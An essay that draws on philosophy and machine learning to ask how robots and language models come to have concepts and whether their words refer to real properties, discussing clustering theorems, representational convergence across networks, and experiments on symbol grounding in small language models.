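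Their answer to that argument depends on the third distinction, between having a concept or not and having it to some degree. They measure the degree as

T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information that the learner must still get from its environment to select it.

To explain the measure, they compare word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. One has only a keyboard. Another also has an unlabelled button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, a third has a button for each of the 19 chapters, and a fourth has one button for the whole book. A user could press the chapter buttons in 19! different orders, so choosing the right one takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits.

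| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text it already has |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 587,000 | 0% |
| A button for each sentence | 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each chapter | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the book | almost none | almost 100% |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94% for the sentence buttons, but they appear to have used natural logarithms there, which do not give an answer in bits.)

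All four programs can express the same texts, but it would be strange to say that they all contain *The Hobbit* equally. On this account, learning means lowering R(c). A learner needs −log₂ p bits to select a hypothesis with probability p, so evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable reduces the number of bits needed to select it. The robot with the mixed steel and glass objects initially considered one kind ten times as likely as two, so it needed about 3.5 bits to select the explanation with two kinds. After testing eight objects, it needed about 0.25 bits. Fodor would call this a change of belief about concepts the robot already had, whereas Rule and Piantadosi count it as a small amount of concept learning.

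The measure also allows for learners whose expectations leave them worse off than having none. For example, people tend to think of events in terms of Newtonian space and time, so R(c) may be higher than T(c) for relativity.

Fodor could reply that R(c) measures how easily a learner can reach a concept, not whether it has the concept. Rule and Piantadosi think his usage would leave little to argue about, since even people who deny that concepts are innate agree that babies have the potential to develop them. They are right that their measure is more useful for studying learners. But applying it to K1 requires a figure for the total information in the concept. An engineer could in principle work this out from the program if K1's content is the robot's detector, but it is much less clear what she should count if the content is the property of being metal.

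### Coyotes outside Granny's house

Another response is to stop asking who has which concept. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, using an imagined simulation. They describe how the simulation would go but report no results from running it.

In the simulation, two virtual toddlers, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes howling outside Granny's house at night. Each infers that some new kind of thing is outside and opens a mental file for it, with an arbitrary label. The next day, Abby sees coyotes at a desert zoo with Granny. She doesn't realise that this kind of animal made the noise, so she opens a second file. Later, both children see wolves on television. Abby takes them for the animals from the zoo, and Billy opens a new file. Finally, Granny tells Carol, a woman she meets in Paris, that she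 saw a coyote at the desert zoo.

| Agent | Label on the file | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Abby | Ω | Coyotes howling at night |
| Abby | θ | Coyotes at the zoo, then wolves on television |
| Billy | Ψ | Coyotes howling at night |
| Billy | Δ | Wolves on television |
| Granny | Δ | Many encounters with coyotes |
| Carol | Ω | Granny's remark |

Abby has two files for coyotes, one of which also covers wolves, while Carol knows only that a coyote is something found in the desert. Oved and colleagues think that settling which of them has the concept of a coyote would add nothing, because someone who can see the whole simulation can already describe each file, what caused it and how well the agents coordinate. They keep *concept tokens*, the particular files in particular minds, and drop *concept types*, such as "the concept of a coyote", which different people are supposed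 to share.

This removes several puzzles. Billy and Granny both use the label Δ, but the table shows that this doesn't give them a concept in common. Kripke described a man, Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to a run-down part of London and decides the city is ugly, without realising that both names refer to the same place. Philosophers have struggled to say whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Like Abby, he has two files for one thing, and we can describe both files without choosing between them.

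Part of Fodor's puzzle can be handled the same way. Before the first taps, the robot had no token K1. Afterwards it had one, which contained no other tokens. An engineer can list the readings that led to K1 and the rules that use it without deciding whether the robot had "the concept of metal" all along.

Psychologists may still want to group similar files, since they study how children in general learn about dogs, not only how Abby does. They could do this with a rough measure of similarity instead of a strict rule about who shares a concept.

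An account of what each file refers to is harder to do without. Oved and colleagues write that Abby's two files refer to the same animals and that she "mistakenly" recognises the wolves. The people who build the virtual world decide which animals are coyotes, but that doesn't settle what θ refers to. If it refers to coyotes, Abby is wrong to add the wolves. If it refers to wild animals that look like dogs, she is right to add them, and her only mistake is thinking they are all one kind.

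## Whether learned clusters follow real properties

Abby put the wolves in the same file as the zoo's coyotes because the animals look alike. A robot that clusters its readings also relies on similarity, and on every view of what a name stands for, that similarity must correspond to something in the world. Even people who think the cluster alone grounds K1 will want K1s to share more than two numbers, since otherwise the name would be of little use for prediction.

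Two theorems show that similarity depends on choices someone must make before looking at the data. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem concerns the choice of features, and Kleinberg's impossibility theorem concerns how an algorithm uses the distances between objects.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two distinct objects share equally many properties unless some properties count for more than others. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

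Take three objects: a steel pan, a brass bell and a wooden block. For the purposes of the theorem, a property is any way of picking out some of the objects and leaving out the rest. Three objects allow 2³ = 8 such properties:

- one that is true of nothing
- three that are true of a single object
- three that are true of two objects (the pan and the bell, the pan and the block, or the bell and the block)
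- one that is true of everything.

The pan and the bell share two of these properties, one true of only those two and one true of all three objects. The pan and the block also share two, and so do the bell and the block. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can either have or lack a property the pair shares.

The theorem describes what happens when all properties count equally. Being metal may well be a real property, while the one true of only the pan and the block is not, and that would be a reason to give "metal" more weight. If "metal" counts three times, the pan and the bell score 4 and the other pairs score 2. Giving the extra weight to the property that only the pan and the block share would make those two the most alike.

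Counting only basic features doesn't avoid the problem, because it isn't clear which features are basic. Suppose the hammer robot again records only whether an object's pitch is high or low and whether its decay is long or short. A second robot records pitch and "match", which is true of an object if a high pitch comes with a long decay or a low pitch with a short one. Both robots store the same information, since either robot's features can be computed from the other's. But they rank different objects as most similar to object A, which has a high pitch and a long decay.

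| Object compared with A | Features shared (pitch, decay) | Features shared (pitch, match) |
|---|---|---|
| High pitch, short decay | 1 | 1 |
| Low pitch, long decay | 1 | 0 |
| Low pitch, short decay | 0 | 1 |

"Match" seems artificial to us because we would define it in terms of pitch and decay, but the second robot would have to define decay in terms of pitch and match.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both his duckling and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Logic alone doesn't explain this preference, or why we count "metal" and ignore "pan or block".

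One suggestion is to give simpler properties more weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives more weight to sets of objects that a shorter computer program can generate. This would probably favour "metal" over "pan or block". But the length of a program depends partly on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for "match" would favour the second robot's features. The choice of language makes relatively little difference for large sets of data, but it could decide the result for a handful of objects.

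None of this is evidence against real properties. The theorem shows only that a robot cannot find them by counting similarities, so its weights have to come from somewhere else, such as its designers or its history. In animals, they come partly from evolution. An antelope that grouped tigers with zebras because both have stripes would not have survived long. The weights that evolution preserves are useful to the animal, so they have some connection to how things are, though not necessarily to the properties a chemist would choose.

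### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose the features are settled and the robot knows how far apart any two objects are. It still has to divide them into groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that one might want from any method of doing so:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups. A robot that switched from kilohertz and seconds to hertz and milliseconds would find the same groups as before.
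- *Richness*: every possible way of dividing the objects into groups is the method's answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if objects in the same group move closer together and objects in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Scale invariance only requires a method to give the same groups when every axis is stretched by the same factor. The engineer who gave differences in pitch double weight stretched only one axis, so even a scale-invariant method might give her different groups.

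Kleinberg proved that no method has all three properties. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) gives the simplest case, two objects with a single distance between them. Rescaling can turn that distance into any other, so a scale-invariant method must either always put the two objects together or always keep them apart. It therefore cannot satisfy richness, which requires both groupings to be possible.

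With more objects, the proof also needs consistency. Suppose the robot has two steel pans, a brass bell and a wooden block. Richness requires the method to sometimes give a coarse answer, with the three metal objects in one group and the block in another, and sometimes a fine answer, with the pans together and the bell and the block each alone.

Consistency means that if the method gives the coarse answer for one set of distances, it must give it again whenever the distances within groups are small enough and the distances between groups are large enough. The same holds for the fine answer. Suppose distances of at most 1 within groups and at least 2 between groups guarantee the coarse answer, and distances of at most 1 within groups and at least 5 between groups guarantee the fine answer.

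| Distance | At first | Multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two pans | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Between the bell and either pan | 1 | 5 |
| Between the block and any metal object | 10 | 50 |
| Answer that the rules require | Coarse | Fine |

Scale invariance requires the same answer in both columns, so the method cannot exist. The distances would have to be different for other limits, but for any limits there are distances that cause the same conflict.

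A clustering method can have any two of the properties. Kleinberg showed this with *single linkage*, which starts with every object in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest. Which two properties it has depends on the rule for when to stop joining groups.

| When the method stops | What it lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed number of groups, such as two | Richness | It splits A, B and C into two groups even if they are the only objects |
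| When the next gap is over a fixed distance, such as 0.5 | Scale invariance | It finds two groups among the six original objects in kilohertz and seconds, but six groups in hertz and milliseconds |
| When the next gap is over a fixed share of the largest distance, such as 40% | Consistency | It separates three objects with pitches of 1, 2 and 3 kHz, but joins the first two if the third rises to 5 kHz |

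The k-means algorithm that found K1 also uses a fixed number of groups, so it lacks richness. Kleinberg proved that it lacks consistency too. An engineer who chooses a method is therefore choosing which of these faults the robot's names will have.

Consistency is the easiest property to give up. If the pans move very close to each other while the bell stays where it is, we have good reason to see a smaller group that was not there before. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) avoid the conflict by letting a method return a tree of groups within groups, which can include both the coarse grouping and the fine one. Infinitely many methods satisfy the tree versions of Kleinberg's three properties and also give the same result however the objects are labelled. One is a version of single linkage that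 can join more than two groups at a time.

This supports Franklin's preference for hierarchical clustering, but the choice of method still matters because some of the methods that Kuroda and colleagues allow produce trees that contradict each other. However, any finite number of these methods will agree about groups that are far enough from everything else, though the distance required depends on the methods. So a name for an isolated group like the original K1s is less likely to be an accident of the algorithm than a name for a group with close neighbours.

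An isolated group can still mix different materials. Kuroda and colleagues, like Kleinberg, take distances as given. If distance is measured in pitch and decay time, the glass bowl is in the middle of the metal objects, so every method could agree on a group that contains both the bowl and the metal objects.

### Invented words on top of a vision network

Few robots today rely on two measurements that an engineer picked by hand. Many use a neural network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images and that turns each new picture into hundreds of numbers. The choice of features is then implicit in the network's training. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, June 2026), a single-author preprint, tested which words are easy to learn from such features.

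The features came from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on photographs without labels. Vera kept the network frozen, so the experiments could not change how it represented pictures. The pictures came from ten categories, including frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", came from Lewis Carroll. In each round, a learner saw five examples of each of three words and then named new pictures. The simplest learner chose the word whose examples had average features closest to those of the new picture.

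The words had four levels of coherence. At the top level, a word stood for one category. At the other three, it stood for two categories that DINOv2 represents as close together, moderately far apart or very far apart. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the word covers | Average of examples | Stored examples | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 94.3% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
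| Two close categories | 84.7% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Two moderately distant categories | 65.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Two very distant categories | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.5% |

Vera describes the lowest level as approaching chance, but 53% is well above the 33% expected by chance, so even words for odd combinations were partly learnable. Words for two categories came with fewer examples of each category, which may explain some of the drop from the first level to the second. This doesn't explain the later drops, since all the words at those levels covered two categories.

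This result may be circular. Vera defined the levels by distances among DINOv2's features, and the learners used the same features, so it is unsurprising that they found spread-out categories harder. To address this, Vera ran a second test on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs of categories, Vera measured perceptual distance with DINOv2 and semantic distance with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. Vera then picked 25 pairs from each of four types and taught the learners one word for each pair.

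| Accuracy of the averaging learner | Semantically near | Semantically far |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptually near | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Perceptually far | 82.4% | 82.2% |

Perceptual distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy that semantic distance left unexplained (a partial R² of 0.245), while semantic distance accounted for almost none of what perceptual distance left unexplained (0.002). Vera calls the test pre-registered because the rules for interpreting it came before the data, but they were in the project's repository rather than an outside registry. A software error at first made the result look ambiguous under those rules, and Vera reported the correction.

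The test shows that taxonomy doesn't explain the results, but it doesn't fully remove the circularity, because perceptual distance still came from the features that the learners used. The learners received only those features, so semantic relatedness could have helped them only if the features reflected it in a way that the distances between categories didn't capture.

The test is more interesting as evidence about DINOv2. Across all 4,950 pairs, the correlation between perceptual and semantic distance was only 0.155, so categories that have similar features in the network are often unrelated in WordNet. If real kinds match WordNet's tree better than they match appearances, as they do for dolphins and sharks, a robot with these features could easily learn a word that follows the wrong boundary. But WordNet is a human product, and its tree is only a rough guide to what lamps or bottles have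 in common.

The control experiments show that the learners depended on the pictures. Naming accuracy fell to 30% when Vera replaced the features with random numbers. It fell to 0% when Vera attached the features to the wrong pictures, because the learner systematically swapped the three words, just as the digit network read every 0 as a 1. One run with randomly assigned labels gave a suspiciously high 55%, but the average over 100 reshuffles was 34%. A learner could also detect fairly well when a picture matched none of its words, although at the best setting it rejected 30% of the pictures it should have accepted.

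Finally, Vera let several agents learn the same words from different examples and compare their answers. The agents were unanimous on 98% of pictures with feedback from the group and on 93% without it. The feedback hardly changed what they had stored. The average distance between two agents' representations of a word fell by less than 0.002. When Vera gave each agent a small adjustable layer, agents with feedback from the group ended up further apart than agents with random feedback.

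This contrasts with Steels and Belpaeme's simulated agents, whose colour categories became more alike when they communicated. But Vera's agents had little room to improve, as Vera acknowledges, and the result might differ for words that are harder for individual agents. Vera's agents agreed mainly because they all used the same perceptual network, so their agreement is no better evidence about frogs than one agent's answer.

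### Networks with separate training

Agreement between networks with different training would be better evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what we see is only the shadow of a deeper reality. Under the hypothesis, a photograph of a frog and a sentence about a frog are two projections of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data will form much the same model. Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language networks become more alike as they grow more capable. The hypothesis resembles the hope that different minds will find the same natural latents, but it rests mainly on measurements of trained networks.

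Researchers can't compare two networks' numbers directly, because each network has its own axes, so they compare the distances within each network instead. Suppose a vision network puts pictures of cats and dogs 2 units apart, dogs and lorries 8 apart, and cats and lorries 9 apart. A language network puts three unknown words, u, v and w, in a similar arrangement, with u and v 8 apart, u and w 9 apart, and v and w 2 apart. In the best match, u means "lorry", v means "dog" and w means "cat", and nobody had to pair a word with a picture to find it.

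*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys experiments of this kind. Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language networks without any paired examples. On a small task with ten categories, they tried every possible matching and got up to 100% of the categories right. They also used this method to build an image classifier without labelled pictures, which was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Aho and colleagues used known pairs of words and images to have a program match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

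Other studies in the survey compared networks, people and animals. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements, made by people and by two older AI models, about which object in a set is the odd one out. They found that similar dimensions explained the human and model judgements. Cichy and colleagues recorded brain activity in people and macaques looking at the same 92 pictures, and the patterns of similarity matched across the two species. He and colleagues found a weak match between language networks and brain recordings of people listening to stories, with average correlations that were positive but below 0.1.

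Ramidi and Scharp accept that this similarity is real and not just a by-product of how researchers prepare the data. They reject the conclusion that the networks have found a fundamental level of reality and raise three other possible explanations.

Different agents might learn similar clusters because of their algorithms. Two robots that run k-means with two centres will each sort objects into two groups, however many kinds of object there are. Researchers have found the same edge and curve detectors in vision networks with several designs, including one trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Almost any efficient way of encoding photographs would include edge detectors, so shared detectors are weak evidence that the networks also share a category for dogs.

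It might also come from people, whose interests shape the photographs and text that networks learn from. The comparison with macaques reduces this worry a little, but macaques are our relatives and have similar visual systems, and people chose the 92 pictures.

The third possibility is that the similarity depends on conditions on Earth. Every network so far has learned from data that people collected in places where people live, at sizes and speeds that suit human senses. Like the two robots at the workbench that was half steel plate, the networks could be similar because of their shared surroundings.

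These explanations do not rule out that real properties also shape the clusters. Human interests may explain why so many networks have a category for frogs and few have one for each species of lichen, but they don't explain why photographs of frogs resemble one another. That resemblance depends more on the frogs themselves. The evidence suggests that people largely determine which parts of the world the networks learn about, while the objects in those parts largely determine which clusters form. A better test would use data that people had not selected, from sensors very unlike our own. Convergence under those conditions would be much harder to explain by shared data.

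Even then, overall similarity would be a poor guide to what a particular name stands for. Suppose two networks represent 40 objects and differ only over the glass bowl, which one network groups with the metal objects and the other with the rest. The bowl belongs to just 39 of the 780 pairs of objects. The other 95% of distances could be identical in both networks, giving a very high similarity score, even though the bowl is the object that shows whether K1 follows metal or ringing.

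A more direct test of whether a cluster follows a property is to check it against evidence not used to form it, as the hammer robot did when it tried a magnet on a group of objects that all rang alike. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of smells that comes close to this. People sort smells with words such as "citrus" and "woody" without perceiving the structure of the molecules. Kumar and colleagues gave a program only the chemical features of thousands of molecules, and it predicted people's words with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So people's groupings of smells follow something in the chemistry, but not closely enough to tell which chemical property, if any, a word like "citrus" names.

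## What the words and internal features of current AI models refer to

The hammer robot gets readings from objects and has to invent its own names for them. A language model's training text already contains "metal", "spoon" and the other words people use for things on the bench, but a model that learns only from text never gets readings from the things themselves.

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers that gives the token's position in a feature space with many dimensions. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more probable, and words that people use in similar contexts end up close together. The position of "spoon" reflects how people write about spoons, so it isn't obvious that the model's word refers to spoons.

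### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the answers by two kinds of meaning. *Inferential* meaning consists of a word's relations to other words, such as the one that lets us conclude that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. *Referential* meaning is the word's relation to things in the world. Søgaard found five positions in the literature:

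- *No meaning.* The model has learned only which words follow which. John Searle held this view about computers in general, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold it about language models.
- *Inferential meaning only.* The model has learned how words relate to each other, but its words don't refer to anything.
- *Reference through a world model.* The model's words refer because their arrangement inside the model matches the arrangement of things in the world.
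- *Reference through speakers.* The model's words refer because it got them from people whose words refer, much as a name passes from speaker to speaker after a baptism.
- *Reference through feedback.* Only chatbots refer, because people have trained them further by judging their answers.

Søgaard doubts that the first two positions really differ. Language models do well on texts they have never seen, and most are too small to have memorised their training data, so they must have learned some relations between words. Whether we call these relations syntax or inferential meaning may be only a choice of terminology.

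Programs can build a bilingual dictionary by lining up the vectors of two languages, without any translated pairs. Søgaard cites this as evidence for world models, arguing that it would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential meaning. But lining up the vectors requires only the relations within each language, as when distances alone showed that an unknown word meant "lorry".

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a general objection to theories that rely on structure alone. Any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so a match with the world is trivial. Søgaard replies that models use a fixed measure of distance, which makes a chance match much less likely. This defines similarity within the model, but we still need to know which similarities among things in the world count. Søgaard claims evidence only for *weak* reference, which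 connects a word to another representation, such as an image network's, rather than directly to the world.

The view that reference comes through speakers can account for mistakes. If a language model calls the glazed bowl metal, its sentence is false because English speakers use "metal" for metal. Søgaard finds this view too permissive. It implies that a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops can refer to everything in its training text. He also imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one relying on "slams" and the other on "Benny". They learned from the same speakers, so the view gives no reason to say that the first understands the sentence better.

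These examples are stronger evidence against understanding than against reference. When a printer prints a sentence about Aristotle, the name on the page refers to him, though nothing inside the printer does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald similarly argue that a language model's new sentences can have a derivative meaning because the model copies its words from people. We therefore need to ask separately what a model's words refer to and what the internal states that produce them refer to.

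Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model that already answers so well that feedback training changes none of its weights. The model before training and the chatbot after it are identical, yet on that view only the chatbot refers. If people copied both and passed the copies around, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, although nobody could find any difference between them, which Søgaard considers absurd. This is less absurd if reference depends on history, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But this difference in reference would then explain nothing about how the two models behave.

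Søgaard prefers a sixth position, on which world models and human speakers both contribute to what words refer to. He thinks an internal model is the more natural explanation for colour words, and a chain of speakers for proper names.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's internal states can be about the world without a person to interpret them. They retell Bender and Koller's story of a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying telegraph messages between two people on neighbouring islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

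Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and therefore assume that the octopus might never be detected. The question is then whether its messages, however good, have any meaning of their own.

They reject Harnad's answer of connecting words to sensory representations. In their view, this connects one internal representation to another without explaining how the sensory one comes to be about anything. Harnad could reply that an icon of a horse is a pattern that a horse projected onto the senses, so it is already connected to the horse. But a cause alone doesn't settle what the icon represents, as we saw with the bowl, the sound and the microphone current in the case of K1.

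The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. The second condition is close to Millikan's account of what a detector is for.

In a summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. People's experience of the world shapes what they write, so a model that learns from their text has an indirect causal link to the world. We depend on similar links when we read about quarks or ancient cities. As for selection, engineers often train a chatbot further to make its answers more accurate. This training may preserve a state that carries information about Paris because that state helps the model give true answers about the city.

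This argument works best when accuracy determines which answers the training rewards. If people judge the answers, the training rewards whatever they believe. Suppose they all think the glazed bowl is metal. Training will then preserve a state that helps the model agree with them, and it is hard to say whether that state's function is to track metal or to track what people call metal. The scrap dealer avoided this problem because he paid for metal and could presumably tell when he hadn't received it. Training that runs a model's code to see whether it works also avoids much of the problem, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

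Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough for reference, without feedback. Researchers have trained models to predict legal moves in a board game and found internal states that track board positions and affect the models' predictions. Tracking the board helps a model predict the next move, so training could have selected those states for that purpose. Søgaard lists Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think only chatbots refer, but their argument implies that some models trained only to predict text may refer too.

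They also hold that adding cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images may learn only about patterns of pixels. A language model that passes commands to a robot's controller gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves. They find reference more plausible in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully on real objects.

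Even if a model's states represent things, those things may not be what our words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model could track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. A state that responds whenever people write about metal might track something broader or narrower than metal.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to this use of a theory based on functions. He thinks that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language works alongside this connection without creating it. If he is right, no training history could ground a model that has no concerns of its own. But his requirement would also exclude the hammer robot, which has no concerns either.

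### Whether models only borrow their grounding

Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo had rejected eight earlier solutions to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models also fail to solve it, and instead get around it by using text from people who have already solved it.

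They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. If *h* is the person's situation, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every claim in the model's answer is also one that the person could have drawn from the texts. Any extra claim makes the answer a hallucination.

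This condition measures agreement with a set of texts, not reference. Floridi and colleagues count a customer service chatbot's correct answer to a programming question as a failure because the company's texts contain nothing about programming. So a model's words could refer even in an answer that fails this condition.

Their case against grounding depends instead on direct experience, which their diagram shows as an arrow from people to the world. The model has no such arrow. A person who writes "snow is white" has usually seen snow, can act on it, and can be asked to justify the claim. The model has learned which words people put together when they write about snow, and its output yields a claim about snow only after a person interprets it.

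Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's internal states may track features of the world, but they call this tracking "parasitic" because it depends on connections that people made. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in effect that most of our own knowledge is parasitic in this sense. Few of us, for example, have detected a quark. But the comparison is limited, because someone who reads about quarks has already learned many other words by seeing and handling things, while a model trained only on text has learned all its words from text.

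In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) also says that grounding through words depends on direct grounding through the senses and action. A learner can get "zebra" from a description if it has already learned words such as "horse" through the senses. A learner that gets every word from descriptions is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown words.

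The main question is whether a connection that passes entirely through other people can count as the model's own. The model may refer to snow if a causal chain and a suitable history are enough, but not if some of its words must be tied to things without help from other words. Millière (2026) traces disputes like this one to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why the disputes have continued as models improved.

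### Words for the scene and words for speech

Researchers can at least test whether a model connects words to a description of the surroundings. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts also contain notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother.

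Wu and colleagues gave every word two tokens. The *environment token* for "book" appears in the notes, and the *language token* appears in speech. The model receives the two tokens as different numbers, so it can learn that they belong to the same word only from the transcripts.

To test for this connection, the researchers wrote short contexts that were not in the training data. In one, a note states that a child asked for a new book, and the child then starts to say "I love this". The researchers measured how strongly the model expects "book" as the next word, both with this note and with a mismatched note that mentions a toy instead. They used 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches, for a total of 99,000 mismatched tests per model.

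The measure is *surprisal*, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

The *grounding information gain* is the average surprisal in the mismatched contexts minus the average in the matched ones. If the model gives "book" a probability of 1/50 after a note about a book and 1/400 after a note about a toy, the word is eight times as likely in the matched context, so the gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the model had learned no connection between the tokens, the gain would be around zero.

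Wu and colleagues compared three types of model, training each five times from different random starting points. *Transformers*, the type behind most current language models, can use any earlier token when they predict the next one. Mamba-2, a newer design, carries information forward in a running state. The *LSTM*, an older design, also processes text in one direction and compresses earlier tokens into a running summary.

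In the transformers and Mamba-2, surprisal kept falling in the matched contexts but soon levelled off in the mismatched ones, so the gain grew. In the LSTMs, surprisal hardly differed between the two contexts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM compressing what it reads and being unable to look up earlier items by their content. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 also compresses its input.

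Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had only memorised which tokens tend to occur together. They counted how often each word's two tokens appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens, and measured how well these counts predicted each word's gain. In the transformers and Mamba-2, the counts predicted the gain increasingly well early in training and then less well, even as the gain kept growing. The researchers conclude that the models came to rely on something richer than co-occurrence.

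The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model needs to see a pair of tokens together 50 times to learn the connection. Early in training, common pairs will have passed this number and rare ones won't, so the counts will predict the gain well. Once every pair has passed it, the counts will predict very little, even though the model has learned only from co-occurrence. The result does rule out a simple account in which the connection keeps getting stronger in proportion to the logarithm of the count.

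### Switching off attention heads

*Attention heads* are small components of a transformer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wu and colleagues searched a 12-layer transformer for the heads that connect environment tokens to language tokens. Late in training, the connection was strongest in layers 7 to 9, and predictions read from the early layers were still poor.

They found two kinds of head by estimating how much each connection between tokens affected the model's prediction. *Gather heads* move information from earlier words to the environment token. *Aggregate heads* move information from the environment token to the position just before the matching word, where the model predicts that word. They counted a head as one of these kinds only if at least 30% of its total effect followed the corresponding pattern.

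The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero and measured surprisal again. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| After 20,000 training steps | Average number of heads | Average layer | Surprisal with these heads off | Surprisal with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 6.7 | 7.5 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

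Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85, from 4.77. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. Switching off the gather heads did not raise surprisal. Wu and colleagues suggest that the test contexts were so simple that the model didn't need to gather anything.

The effect of the aggregate heads grew during training. After 5,000 steps, the model had only about two of them, and switching them off raised surprisal by 0.13. This is good evidence that the heads help the model use the note to predict the spoken word.

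Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures and conversations about them. The environment tokens were image patches, which DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, had turned into vectors. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object in question. The gain was smaller but still grew with training.

After 300,000 steps, the average surprisal was 7.69. It rose to 8.96 when the researchers switched off about 34 aggregate heads, and to 8.11 when they switched off the same number of random heads. So about a third of the first increase came from losing that many heads, whichever heads they were. The researchers also found heads with this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that handles images and text, but did not systematically test the effect of switching them off.

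### Whether this is grounding in Harnad's sense

In the experiment with transcripts, the "environment" consists of words. A transcriber looked at the scene, decided that the book mattered and the wallpaper didn't, and wrote "book". The model learned that one symbol makes another more likely, as Harnad's learner could learn from the dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can naturally be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to each other.

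The model in the image experiment is closer to the network Harnad proposed, because it learns to predict names from patterns of light that a camera recorded. Painting over an object in the picture makes the model less likely to predict the object's name, so the prediction depends on what the picture shows.

Floridi and colleagues answer that the pixels are still a human-made representation, which the model only connects to another representation. They make a similar argument about robots, which they say process sensor data without experiencing the world. But human eyes also turn light into signals before the brain can use it. The difference must then lie in the experience itself, which would tie grounding to consciousness, though Harnad kept the two separate.

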